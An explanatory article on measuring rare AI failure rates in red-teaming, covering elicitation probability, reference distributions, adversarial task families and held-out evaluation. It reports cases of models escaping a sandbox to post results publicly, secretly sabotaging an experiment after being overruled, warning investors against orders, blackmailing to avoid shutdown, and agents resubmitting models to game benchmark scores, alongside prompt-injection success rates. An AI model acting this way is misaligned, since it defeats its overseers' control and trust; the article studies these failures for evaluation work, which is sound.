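# Measuring rare failures in AI red-teaming with pass criteria fixed in advance

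## What a rare failure rate is and why an average hides it

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs and situations in which an AI system does something harmful or forbidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red teams can adapt their attempts to the system they are testing. They usually produce a set of examples, which prove that a failure can happen but give little idea how often. Finding no examples is only limited evidence that a system has no failures. According to the same report, red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

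A red-team evaluation can also measure how often a system fails. The evaluators first write down what counts as a failure, where the test inputs come from and what failure rate they will accept. Then they run the system many times, count the failures and apply the rule they wrote. Very rare failures are worth measuring this way because models are deployed at large scale. Suppose a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, it will produce one harmful output a day on average. A test of a hundred such queries would almost certainly produce no harmful outputs.

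A company might use an AI assistant to move files, change settings and run scripts on its computer systems. Each task has a scope, such as certain folders on one server, and any action outside that scope is a failure. The company will tolerate a failure in 1 of 1,000 tasks. Its evaluators have built a test with 30 task families, each a set of tasks that share one mechanism by which the assistant could fail. In one family, for example, a file might contain instructions that contradict the user's. In another, the assistant might lack a permission but have an obvious way around it.

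OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such failure. An internal model was told to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment that should have kept it from outside systems) and made the public submission. A single incident, without a count of comparable runs, doesn't give a failure rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, mentions actions that the user had not asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". Whether they are low enough for a company with a limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on what counts as a failure and which tasks the rate covers.

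Some definitions make this precise. A run is one complete trial: an input arrives, the model produces an output, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the run counts as a failure. For the company's assistant, the input is the task, its scope and the state of the systems at the start, and the output is everything the assistant then writes and does. The failure rate is the probability that one run, with its input drawn from a stated distribution, ends in the defined failure. Write $D$ for the distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ for the model's distribution of outputs given input $x$, and $f(x,o)=1$ when the grader calls output $o$ a failure. Then

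$$R=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;o\sim M(x)}\big[f(x,o)=1\big].$$

### Which input arrives, and which output follows

That formula includes two random draws, one for the input and one for the model's response to it. The response is random because a language model normally picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most likely candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which in principle removes the randomness from the second draw.

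An assistant's behaviour can vary more when it works through many steps, because an early difference changes what it sees afterwards. OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, but warned that the replays might not reproduce the misbehaviour because of randomness and because nobody can rebuild the original environment perfectly.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two draws with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that one fixed input $x$ produces the failure when the model's output is sampled. This is the elicitation probability, and the failure rate $R$ is its average over inputs. Since a run either fails or does not,

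$$\underbrace{R(1-R)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)]}_{\text{data variance}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big]}_{\text{prediction variance}}.$$

Data variance comes from differences between inputs, and prediction variance comes from differences between answers to the same input. For pass/fail results, their sum depends only on the average. The average and the total variance can therefore be the same whether all the variance is data variance or all of it is prediction variance.

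Two imaginary models show how much this matters. Both fail in 1% of runs. The even model has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt. The concentrated model always fails on one prompt in 100 and never fails on the other 99. For both of them the total variance is 0.0099. In the even model all of it is prediction variance, and in the concentrated model all of it is data variance. A test that runs each prompt once will find about 1% of failures either way, and no analysis of those results, however clever, can tell the models apart. Running each prompt repeatedly does tell them apart:

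| Samples per prompt | Even model: prompts with at least one failure | Concentrated model: prompts with at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 1% |

The figures for the even model come from $1-0.99^k$, the probability of at least one failure in $k$ independent samples.

Suppose the company's assistant performs the same backup job every night. If its failures are concentrated in a few jobs and this is one of them, the assistant steps out of scope on the first night, somebody notices, and a fix for that job removes the problem. If its failures are spread evenly across jobs, this one will probably run well for weeks, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the first hundred nights, and there is no bad prompt to fix. The 1% average fits both situations, although they call for different responses.

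Real models have a good deal of the even kind of risk. Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, which their developers had trained to be safe, on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks (trick wordings meant to get around a refusal). Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful.

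| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward the right-hand column if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the column shows roughly what share of requests have an elicitation probability of around 1 in 10,000 or higher. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not mean that three quarters of the model's answers were harmful, and most of the elicitation probabilities for those requests could be tiny.

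The comparison of models is a bigger problem for ordinary safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more past 1,000 samples per request. The rest of the ranking stays the same. But the greedy rates of 1.6% and 1.0% are only five and three of the 313 requests, so the greedy test separates Phi-4 from Llama-3.1-8B by two requests, while 10,000 samples separate them by 47 percentage points.

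Two things weaken the experiment somewhat. The columns differ in temperature as well as number of samples, so part of the jump may come from the switch away from greedy decoding, though the switch cannot explain why the count kept rising as samples accumulated. The judge can also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests that received only harmless answers would still end up in the right-hand column. Olmo-3-7B's rate of 17.9% under the same judge is some evidence against false alarms on that scale, although a judge may well make more mistakes with one model's style than with another's.

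Smaller experiments also show that testing a prompt only a few times can miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful answers at every temperature tested when each prompt was sampled 100 times, and concludes that a test with three or fewer samples per prompt cannot guarantee failure-free behaviour. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single-sample test misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, answers flipped between refusal and compliance at a mean rate of 7.8%, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, which is sensible for deciding whether a model usually refuses a prompt. Three samples do very little to detect rare failures, because a prompt with a 1% elicitation probability will show a failure in only about 3% of such tests.

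### Measures of risk and the decisions they serve

If the average leaves out so much, the natural remedy is to describe the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities, and above all its tail, the small part that holds the most extreme cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set out a family of measures for this purpose. They all start from the elicitation probability of a single input, which Angell and colleagues call query-risk:

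$$p(x)=\Pr_{o\sim M(x)}\big[f(x,o)=1\big].$$

This number is useful for decisions about one known input. For example, an engineer who has changed the assistant after an incident wants to know whether, and how often, the task that caused it still fails. A single successful rerun is not enough to determine either.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ sampled inputs:

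$$W_n=\max_{1\le i\le n}\,p(x_i).$$

The maximum failure rate across prompts matters for misuse because somebody who tries many wordings needs only one that works reliably, and can then reuse it or share it. This makes it the relevant measure for a developer deciding whether a safeguard will hold against $n$ different attempts. The maximum tends to grow with $n$, which is why Jones and colleagues forecast it for large deployments from small tests.

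Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level $\tau$:

$$F_\tau=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)>\tau\big].$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5, for example, behaviour frequency counts the inputs on which the model fails more often than not. This helps in deciding whether there are enough reliably bad inputs to justify a filter or more training, and whether a repair has reduced their number. But it ignores failure rates below $\tau$. The even model has a behaviour frequency of zero at any $\tau$ of 1% or higher, although it still fails in one run out of 100.

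Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of $n$ inputs is run once:

$$A_n=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

Aggregate risk is the measure for a release decision in which a single failure would be a disaster. Jones and colleagues studied it with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and found that it can be high even when no individual query has a high elicitation probability. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, at least one failure is practically certain.

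On a sample of 100 inputs, the two imaginary models compare as follows.

| Measure | Even model | Concentrated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Worst-query risk, 100 inputs | 1% | 100% if the sample includes a bad prompt (63% chance), otherwise 0 |
| Behaviour frequency, level 50% | 0 | 1% |
| Aggregate risk, 100 inputs | 63% | 63% on average (100% or 0 for a given sample) |

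The last row shows when an average is enough. If the inputs are independent draws from $D$, the expected aggregate risk is $1-(1-R)^n$, which for a given $n$ depends only on the failure rate. A company can therefore rely on the average if it cares only about the total number of out-of-scope actions and its tasks are always new and unrelated. The average is much less useful if the same tasks recur, someone searches for tasks that cause failures, or the company wants to know what to fix. Even a system exactly at the company's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a day with 1,000 independent tasks.

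All of these measures treat failure as a matter of yes or no. Out-of-scope actions differ enormously in how bad they are. Among the incidents that OpenAI judged to be of low severity, its model had logged in to other running machines under its owner's name without good reason, and had issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill, had the command not timed out. Deleting a customer database would belong elsewhere on the scale. If the grader gives each run a severity score $s(x,o)$, the evaluators can estimate the probability that the score reaches a threshold $t$:

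$$S_t=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;o\sim M(x)}\big[s(x,o)\ge t\big].$$

A company can then set a separate limit for each of several thresholds, tolerating minor violations more often than destructive ones. A yes-or-no failure rate uses a single threshold and often hides the choice of where to put it. In the experiment with the 313 requests, "harmful" meant a judge's score of at least 0.75, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have produced at least as many failures.

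### A rate belongs to a distribution of inputs

Every formula so far, except the one for a single input, contains $D$ or a sample drawn from it. $D$ is the reference distribution, the stated distribution of inputs to which a failure rate refers. Without it, "the model fails in 1 of 1,000 runs" has no definite meaning, just as "this car breaks down once in 1,000 trips" means little unless we know whether the trips were to the supermarket or across a desert.

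The clearest demonstration is *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method named RareTrap. The researchers measured two failures that waste computing resources. In over-generation, an answer runs to 20,000 tokens or more; in degenerate repetition, the model repeats itself until its score on a repetition scale reaches 0.99. RareTrap generates its prompts rather than taking them from people. It converts random numbers into strings of 40 tokens with the help of a second language model, the surrogate, whose internal map of the vocabulary determines which tokens come up. Changing the surrogate therefore changes the distribution of prompts, and everything else could stay the same. On the open-weight models, the researchers used greedy decoding, so only the input varied.

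The paper reports that changing the surrogate moved the estimated probability by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest gap in its tables is a factor of about 59. In that case, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 over-generated on 54.5% of the prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and on 0.93% when the surrogate was the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Neither kind of surrogate gave consistently higher figures, so there is no correction factor to apply.

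Changing the surrogate also changes comparisons between models. On prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B have similar rates of degenerate repetition, at 5.7% and 5.0%. On prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fails seven times as often as Qwen3.8-27B. Eshra and colleagues rightly conclude that a new surrogate changes the quantity being measured, rather than disturbing a failure rate intrinsic to the model. They add that their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of failure rates in deployment. We should expect results in other tests to depend on the surrogate too, but not by the same factor of 59, because strings assembled from random numbers are very different from anything a user would type.

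Ordinary rewording can also change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. They estimated the elicitation probabilities by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. For Phi-4, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million, while a rewrite with practically the same meaning had a probability of 19%. The paper's table lists the worst rewrite of each set, so the typical shift is smaller. Still, anyone who builds a test with one fixed wording per request has chosen a distribution of prompts, even if unintentionally.

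Researchers do not all hold the same things fixed, which makes their failure rates hard to compare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes work that fixes the prompt and samples many outputs from its own approach, which samples the prompts and decodes deterministically. Under truly deterministic decoding, each prompt's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, so the failure rate equals the behaviour frequency. A model that looks safe under this approach can still have a small, similar chance of failing on every prompt when its outputs are sampled.

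Three kinds of reference distribution are common in practice. One is ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response in each, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those responses as a forecast. Such a rate can be compared directly with a limit like 1 in 1,000 if the sampled traffic resembles future traffic. Their sample excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so it would be of little use for predicting how an assistant with access to a company's servers would behave. Finding rare failures in ordinary traffic also takes a very large sample. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million;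 the chance is about 10%.

Evaluators can instead choose a stress distribution, a set of inputs on which they expect trouble. Failures are then common enough to count, but the rate no longer describes normal use. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI describes one such set, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and says that error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic". Anthropic gives a similar warning about the frequencies it reports for scenarios found in a search for interesting failures. The details of those scenarios had often been tailored to the models used in the search, so a lower rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. This is a serious problem for rankings, because the model that evaluators searched hardest can look the worst.

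It is easy to confuse making tests realistic with making them representative. OpenAI writes that an evaluation should reflect the distribution and length of tasks in real deployment, and for that reason it built adversarial tests from failures it had observed. Such tests are realistic in their details, but they don't reflect how often situations occur in deployment, because they contain past failures and leave out the uneventful work in between.

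When an attacker has a fixed number of attempts, the unit is the whole set of attempts rather than a single run, and the failure rate is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attacker repeats the same attempt against the same target, this is $\operatorname{E}_x[1-(1-p(x))^k]$, which depends on the spread of the elicitation probabilities as well as their average. The usual test case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The lower observed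 rates suggest that some targets were easy to attack and others very hard, something like a blend of the even and the concentrated model.

More recent models do better, but the result still depends mostly on the number of attempts. On the benchmark discussed in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The environment a model runs in can matter even more. In the system card figures VentureBeat gives for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the rate by the 200th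 attempt to 57.1%.

The company with the assistant therefore has to state which tasks its limit of 1 in 1,000 covers. If the limit covers ordinary tasks, the company can't directly use the failure rate over the 30 task families, because the evaluators picked those families for the trouble they might cause and chose how much weight to give each. To convert the result into a rate for ordinary work, they would have to know how often each mechanism comes up in that work. If the limit covers the families themselves, it is a stricter standard, and a reasonable one, but the company should not then tell its customers that the assistant oversteps in fewer than 1 of every 1,000 tasks they give it.

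## Building adversarial task families and keeping some unseen

If the company applies its limit of 1 in 1,000 to the 30 task families rather than to ordinary work, the result depends on which kinds of failure the evaluators thought of and whether the engineers who improved the assistant had already seen the tasks.

To build adversarial task families, evaluators list the mechanisms by which the assistant could step out of scope, write one family for each mechanism, vary everything in the family except the mechanism, and check that a model known to misbehave fails the tasks. They set some of the families aside, unseen, before anyone starts improving the assistant.

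### From mechanisms to tasks

A mechanism is a reason the failure happens. "The assistant lacks a permission and can reach a way around it" is a mechanism, while "database tasks" is a topic, since a database task can fail for many reasons. The distinction matters because a repair may work on one mechanism and not on others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separate models that lie under pressure from models that lie because they are instructed to, and warn that a fix for one need not work for the other. If evaluators mixed both kinds of task in a single "deception" family, a repair that fixed only lying under pressure would look like a moderate improvement in honesty overall.

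The company can start the list with its incident reports, then go through its table of permissions and ask, for each thing the assistant may not do, whether it could get the same result some other way. Published investigations add mechanisms that a company might not think of. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures by imagining a situation in which one would do harm, writing it up as a simulated deployment and running models through it. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the users and tools around the model under test, and then read the transcripts themselves.

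In one scenario, a research agent at a fictional AI project has objected to an experiment. The project lead replies that the decision is final, and the experiment is due to run that night. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered in 11 of 20, always openly. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud on a founder's laptop and warned his investors after he had told it to stop. The founder had not authorized the warning, though many people would sympathize with it. A company that thinks of scope violations as carelessness would probably not have listed "the assistant disagrees with a decision" as a mechanism. It should also decide in advance to count open violations as violations, even if they are less serious than hidden ones.

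Four of the company's 30 families might look like this:

| Family | Situation | Acceptable behaviour | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous permission | A user asks for a clean-up of "the project's files", and some of them are in a folder that another team shares | Clean up the folders that clearly belong to the project and ask about the shared one | Changing or deleting files in the shared folder |
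| Blocked task | The assistant lacks a permission it needs, and an account with wider rights is within reach | Report what it could not do and what access it would need | Using the other account |
| Deadline | A report is due in minutes, and the only fast method involves a server outside the scope | Deliver a late or partial report and explain why | Using that server |
| Misleading tool output | A log file that the assistant has to read contains a line claiming to widen its scope | Finish the original task and mention the line | Acting on the line |

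Each situation must allow an acceptable response, or the test will only measure whether the assistant can do the impossible. But an assistant that refused every task would pass all four families and be useless. To check for this, the evaluators can write a second version of some tasks that uses the same servers and similar wording but clearly permits the action. If the assistant also refuses these versions, its clean record in the family means little.

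Within a family, the evaluators vary surface details such as server names, file types, the user's tone, the length of the task and the point at which the obstacle appears. They have to vary these widely because failures can depend on details that nobody would suspect. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned grade-school math problems into templates and produced about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. In one template, where some fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures came from versions in which that fraction was 2/7. In other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 81% of those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

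If the researchers had written the juggling problem only once, with a fraction of 1/2, they would have missed most of the failures. If one value out of 20 causes nearly all the failures, a family with five randomly chosen values has only a one in four chance of including it. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over many answers to each problem, which removes scattered mistakes and makes the remaining ones look more concentrated. Some of their templates also had failures spread much more evenly. An assistant's decision to use someone else's account may not depend on a single number in this way, but evaluators can easily check by recording the surface features of every task and comparing failures across them.

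### Generating scenarios and checking that they work

Writing hundreds of varied tasks by hand is slow. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that automates much of the work. The user writes a configuration file, called a seed, that contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the settings. A language model then analyses how the behaviour might arise and writes scenarios meant to elicit it, each with a situation, a simulated user and an environment. A model plays the user and the tools in a conversation with the target model until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and the tool reports the share of transcripts that reach a threshold, which Gupta and colleagues set at 7.

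One of the settings controls diversity. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each. Evaluators learn less from these 50 transcripts than from 50 that each use a different scenario, but they can easily forget this when they count their data. To avoid this mistake, Chen and colleagues admit a benchmark to their study only if it has at least 25 separately graded cases, and they count a set generated from templates by its underlying scenarios rather than its rows.

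The models that write the scenarios and play the user both affect the result. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, political questions written by GPT-5 were largely neutral, while those written by Grok 4 leaned more Democratic. In a different experiment, they kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that played the user. A model built to grow more and more cheerful scored only about one point above an ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points above it when the other models did. A comparison of the assistant before and after a repair should therefore use the same seed and the same models in both roles. Gupta and colleagues ask people to cite the seed with any Bloom result.

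A more specific drawback for the company is that Bloom simulates the tools. A model writes whatever the file system or server would have returned, so the assistant never changes a real file. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom cannot capture behaviour that depends on actual consequences. To test for out-of-scope actions, it makes more sense to generate the scenarios automatically and run them on disposable copies of real servers, where a log records exactly which files the assistant touched.

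Evaluators need to know that a failure could show up in their tasks. If a task family produces no failures, the assistant may be safe, but the shortcut may also have been too hard to find, or the grader may not recognize a failure. Testing a model known to misbehave helps rule out the last two explanations. Gupta and colleagues wrote instructions that made a Claude model exhibit each of ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or hard-coding the answers to software tests. They ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the ordinary model, repeated this three times, and hid the instructions from the judge. The scores clearly separated the two models for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

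This is a fairly easy check to pass. A model told to flatter will do so at nearly every opportunity, while the company is worried about an assistant that steps out of scope in one task out of 1,000. Passing the check shows that the family gives a model the opportunity to fail and that the grader can detect the failure, but not that the family would provoke a failure in a model with a subtle flaw. The company could run the check twice, once with an assistant told to finish every task no matter what and once with an old version that caused a real incident. If the old version never fails in the family that evaluators based on that incident, they have probably left out whatever caused it.

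Some reading by hand is still necessary. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses, partly to confirm that the responses show the behaviour in question and not a misunderstanding of the test. They also drop a benchmark if the untrained model scores below 0.05 on it, because a score that low may reflect a lack of ability rather than bad behaviour. A lack of ability can also make a model look safe. For example, an assistant may leave the other account alone only because it can't work out how to use it.

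### Why the split has to run between families

Engineers will use some of the families to improve the assistant, so the evaluators must hold back other whole families for the deciding run. Suppose they instead pooled all the tasks and set aside a random fifth, as is usual in machine learning. With 30 families of 100 tasks each, this would hold back about 20 tasks in each family and leave the engineers the other 80. Every hidden task would then closely resemble dozens of the tasks used for training.

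Suppose that training teaches the assistant to recognize the mechanisms it has seen, so that it now fails in 0.05% of tasks with a familiar mechanism and 3% of tasks with an unfamiliar one. On the random fifth, the evaluators would measure 0.05% and conclude that the assistant is comfortably within the limit. On families that the engineers never saw, they would measure 3%, which is 30 times the limit. Both figures are correct, but new items from a familiar family test whether the assistant remembers the mechanism, while a held-out family tests whether its good behaviour generalises. The 3% is more worrying because customers will sooner or later create situations that nobody at the company had listed.

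Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured the result with honeypots, which are situations that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The three kinds they used tested for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Before the training, the model chose the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

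The researchers first generated many honeypots closely resembling the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced better transcripts by temporarily adding instructions about ethics and transparency to the prompt, so that the assistant discussed its values instead of merely ignoring the temptation. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

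Training on near-copies of the honeypots almost eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots, but did not reduce it in held-out automated audits, which covered a broader set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

They also trained the model on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant in these conversations faces no temptation itself and takes no actions. This improved the honeypot results as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies did, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audit. An evaluator with only the honeypot results would have had no reason to prefer it.

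The released models also fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. This evidence is less conclusive because the two models differ in many other ways. Anthropic also wrote the training data, the honeypots and the audit in all of these comparisons, so an outsider's audit might have found different results.

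Chen and colleagues got better generalisation. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models. For each kind, the agents could optimise scores on three to five benchmarks, and one more was hidden from them. In all ten cases, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise, which is a good reason to give engineers many development families rather than one large one.

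The results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that had the same mechanism as the visible ones but differed in scenario, subject area or format. For prompt injection, for example, only the hidden benchmark gave the model tools. Their result therefore shows that a repair can carry over to new circumstances. For the company's purposes, the hidden benchmarks are closer to a demanding set of new tasks from a known family than to a held-out family. The result doesn't show whether an assistant trained not to borrow accounts will also respect an ambiguous permission.

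A more thorough design leaves out one family at a time. The engineers train an assistant on 29 families, test it on the remaining one, and repeat the process until they have tested on all 30. Every family contributes to the estimate, and the results show which mechanisms an assistant handles poorly when it has trained only on the other families. But this requires training 30 separate assistants, none of which is the one the company will release, so the design measures how well the training procedure generalises. If the company then trains its final assistant on all 30 families, it has no unseen family left to test it on. The design is most practical for things that are easy to rebuild, such as a filter or a set of written instructions.

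For the release decision, the company needs a fixed split of the task families. It might give its engineers 20 families, withhold ten until the deciding run, and report results for the two groups separately. Ten families are few to generalise from, however many tasks each contains. Families with closely related mechanisms should go on the same side of the split. For instance, the blocked task and the deadline both tempt the assistant to take a shortcut, so one isn't really new to an assistant trained on the other.

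Even a properly locked family probably reflects the same assumptions about how an assistant goes wrong as the development families, because the same people wrote both. An outside team can help if the company gives it the definition of a failure and access to a test environment, but not the list of mechanisms. People who administer servers for a living, or break into them, will think of situations that the assistant's developers would not. However, an outside family may be harder than the others or use a different reading of "scope", so a higher failure rate in it is not necessarily evidence of poor generalisation. The twin tasks and the model known to misbehave can also help show whether the outside tasks measure the same failure.

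### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out family doesn't stay held out forever. Anthropic says evaluations become obsolete when they end up in the training data of new models, or when models become so capable that the evaluations no longer test anything of interest.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case of the training-data problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each from a real issue in a public software project. A model passes a task if its code satisfies hidden tests. Three engineers checked each candidate task before OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers then used it widely to compare their models.

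To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 knew the solutions and had 15 turns to get each model to reveal what it remembered. Each model could reproduce the original solution or specific wording from the problem statement for some tasks. Given little more than a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the exact code change. OpenAI used another judge model to check that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much itself. This is good evidence that some tasks had leaked, but it doesn't show how many, or how much the leaks raised any model's score.

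The same audit also found faults in the tasks themselves. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The tests or the description had serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One task's tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that solved everything except these 82 tasks would have scored roughly 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included a detail from the software's release notes that the task did not supply. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect only better recall.

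OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and engineers who reviewed the tasks separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

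A task family can become a less reliable test with repeated use even if no task leaks, because each use gives the engineers some information. Suppose they try ten versions of the assistant, each with a true failure rate of 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, and run each on 1,000 independent held-out tasks. Each version has a 13.5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is a 77% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the engineers release that version and report its result, they will have passed an assistant that is no better than the other nine.

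In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitoring system flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had, on its own initiative, resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The human researchers used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further tests, so they stopped treating that benchmark as a final test of the method. They relied instead on Petri audits, which had played no part in the selection.

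A known task family can lose its value as a test fastest when engineers make repairs aimed at it. An engineer who reads a transcript of the assistant using the wrong account will naturally write a rule about accounts. The rule may be good, but the family then mainly tests whether the rule works. The honeypots lost value in the same way once Kutasov and colleagues had trained on near-copies of them.

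The company can plan for all this with a few rules, which it should write down before the first deciding run:

- Once an engineer has seen a family's tasks or transcripts, it becomes a development family for good. Until then, engineers learn only the combined result for the held-out families, since even a table of failures by family would show them where to aim a repair.
- A held-out family decides one release. If the assistant fails and the engineers repair it, the next attempt needs families that played no part in the last one.
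- Evaluators write the tasks privately and store them behind a password. They also put a canary string in every file, a unique marker that lets developers filter the file out of training data. This only works if developers do the filtering, so evaluators should also ask each new model to complete the text of a few tasks, and retire the family if it can.
- If the model known to misbehave stops failing in a family, or a review finds broken tasks, the evaluators repair or replace the family and correct any earlier results that relied on it.
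- A replacement goes through the same checks as the original. For one round, the evaluators run the old and new families on the same assistant, so that nobody mistakes a harder test for a worse assistant.

Under these rules, the company could use up ten families with every release, and each replacement needs a new mechanism, not just new server names. Building replacements takes a lot of work, and the evaluators may run out of ideas. New incidents, outside teams and newly added tools will supply some mechanisms. Engineers can still run retired families after every change to check that old failures have not come back.

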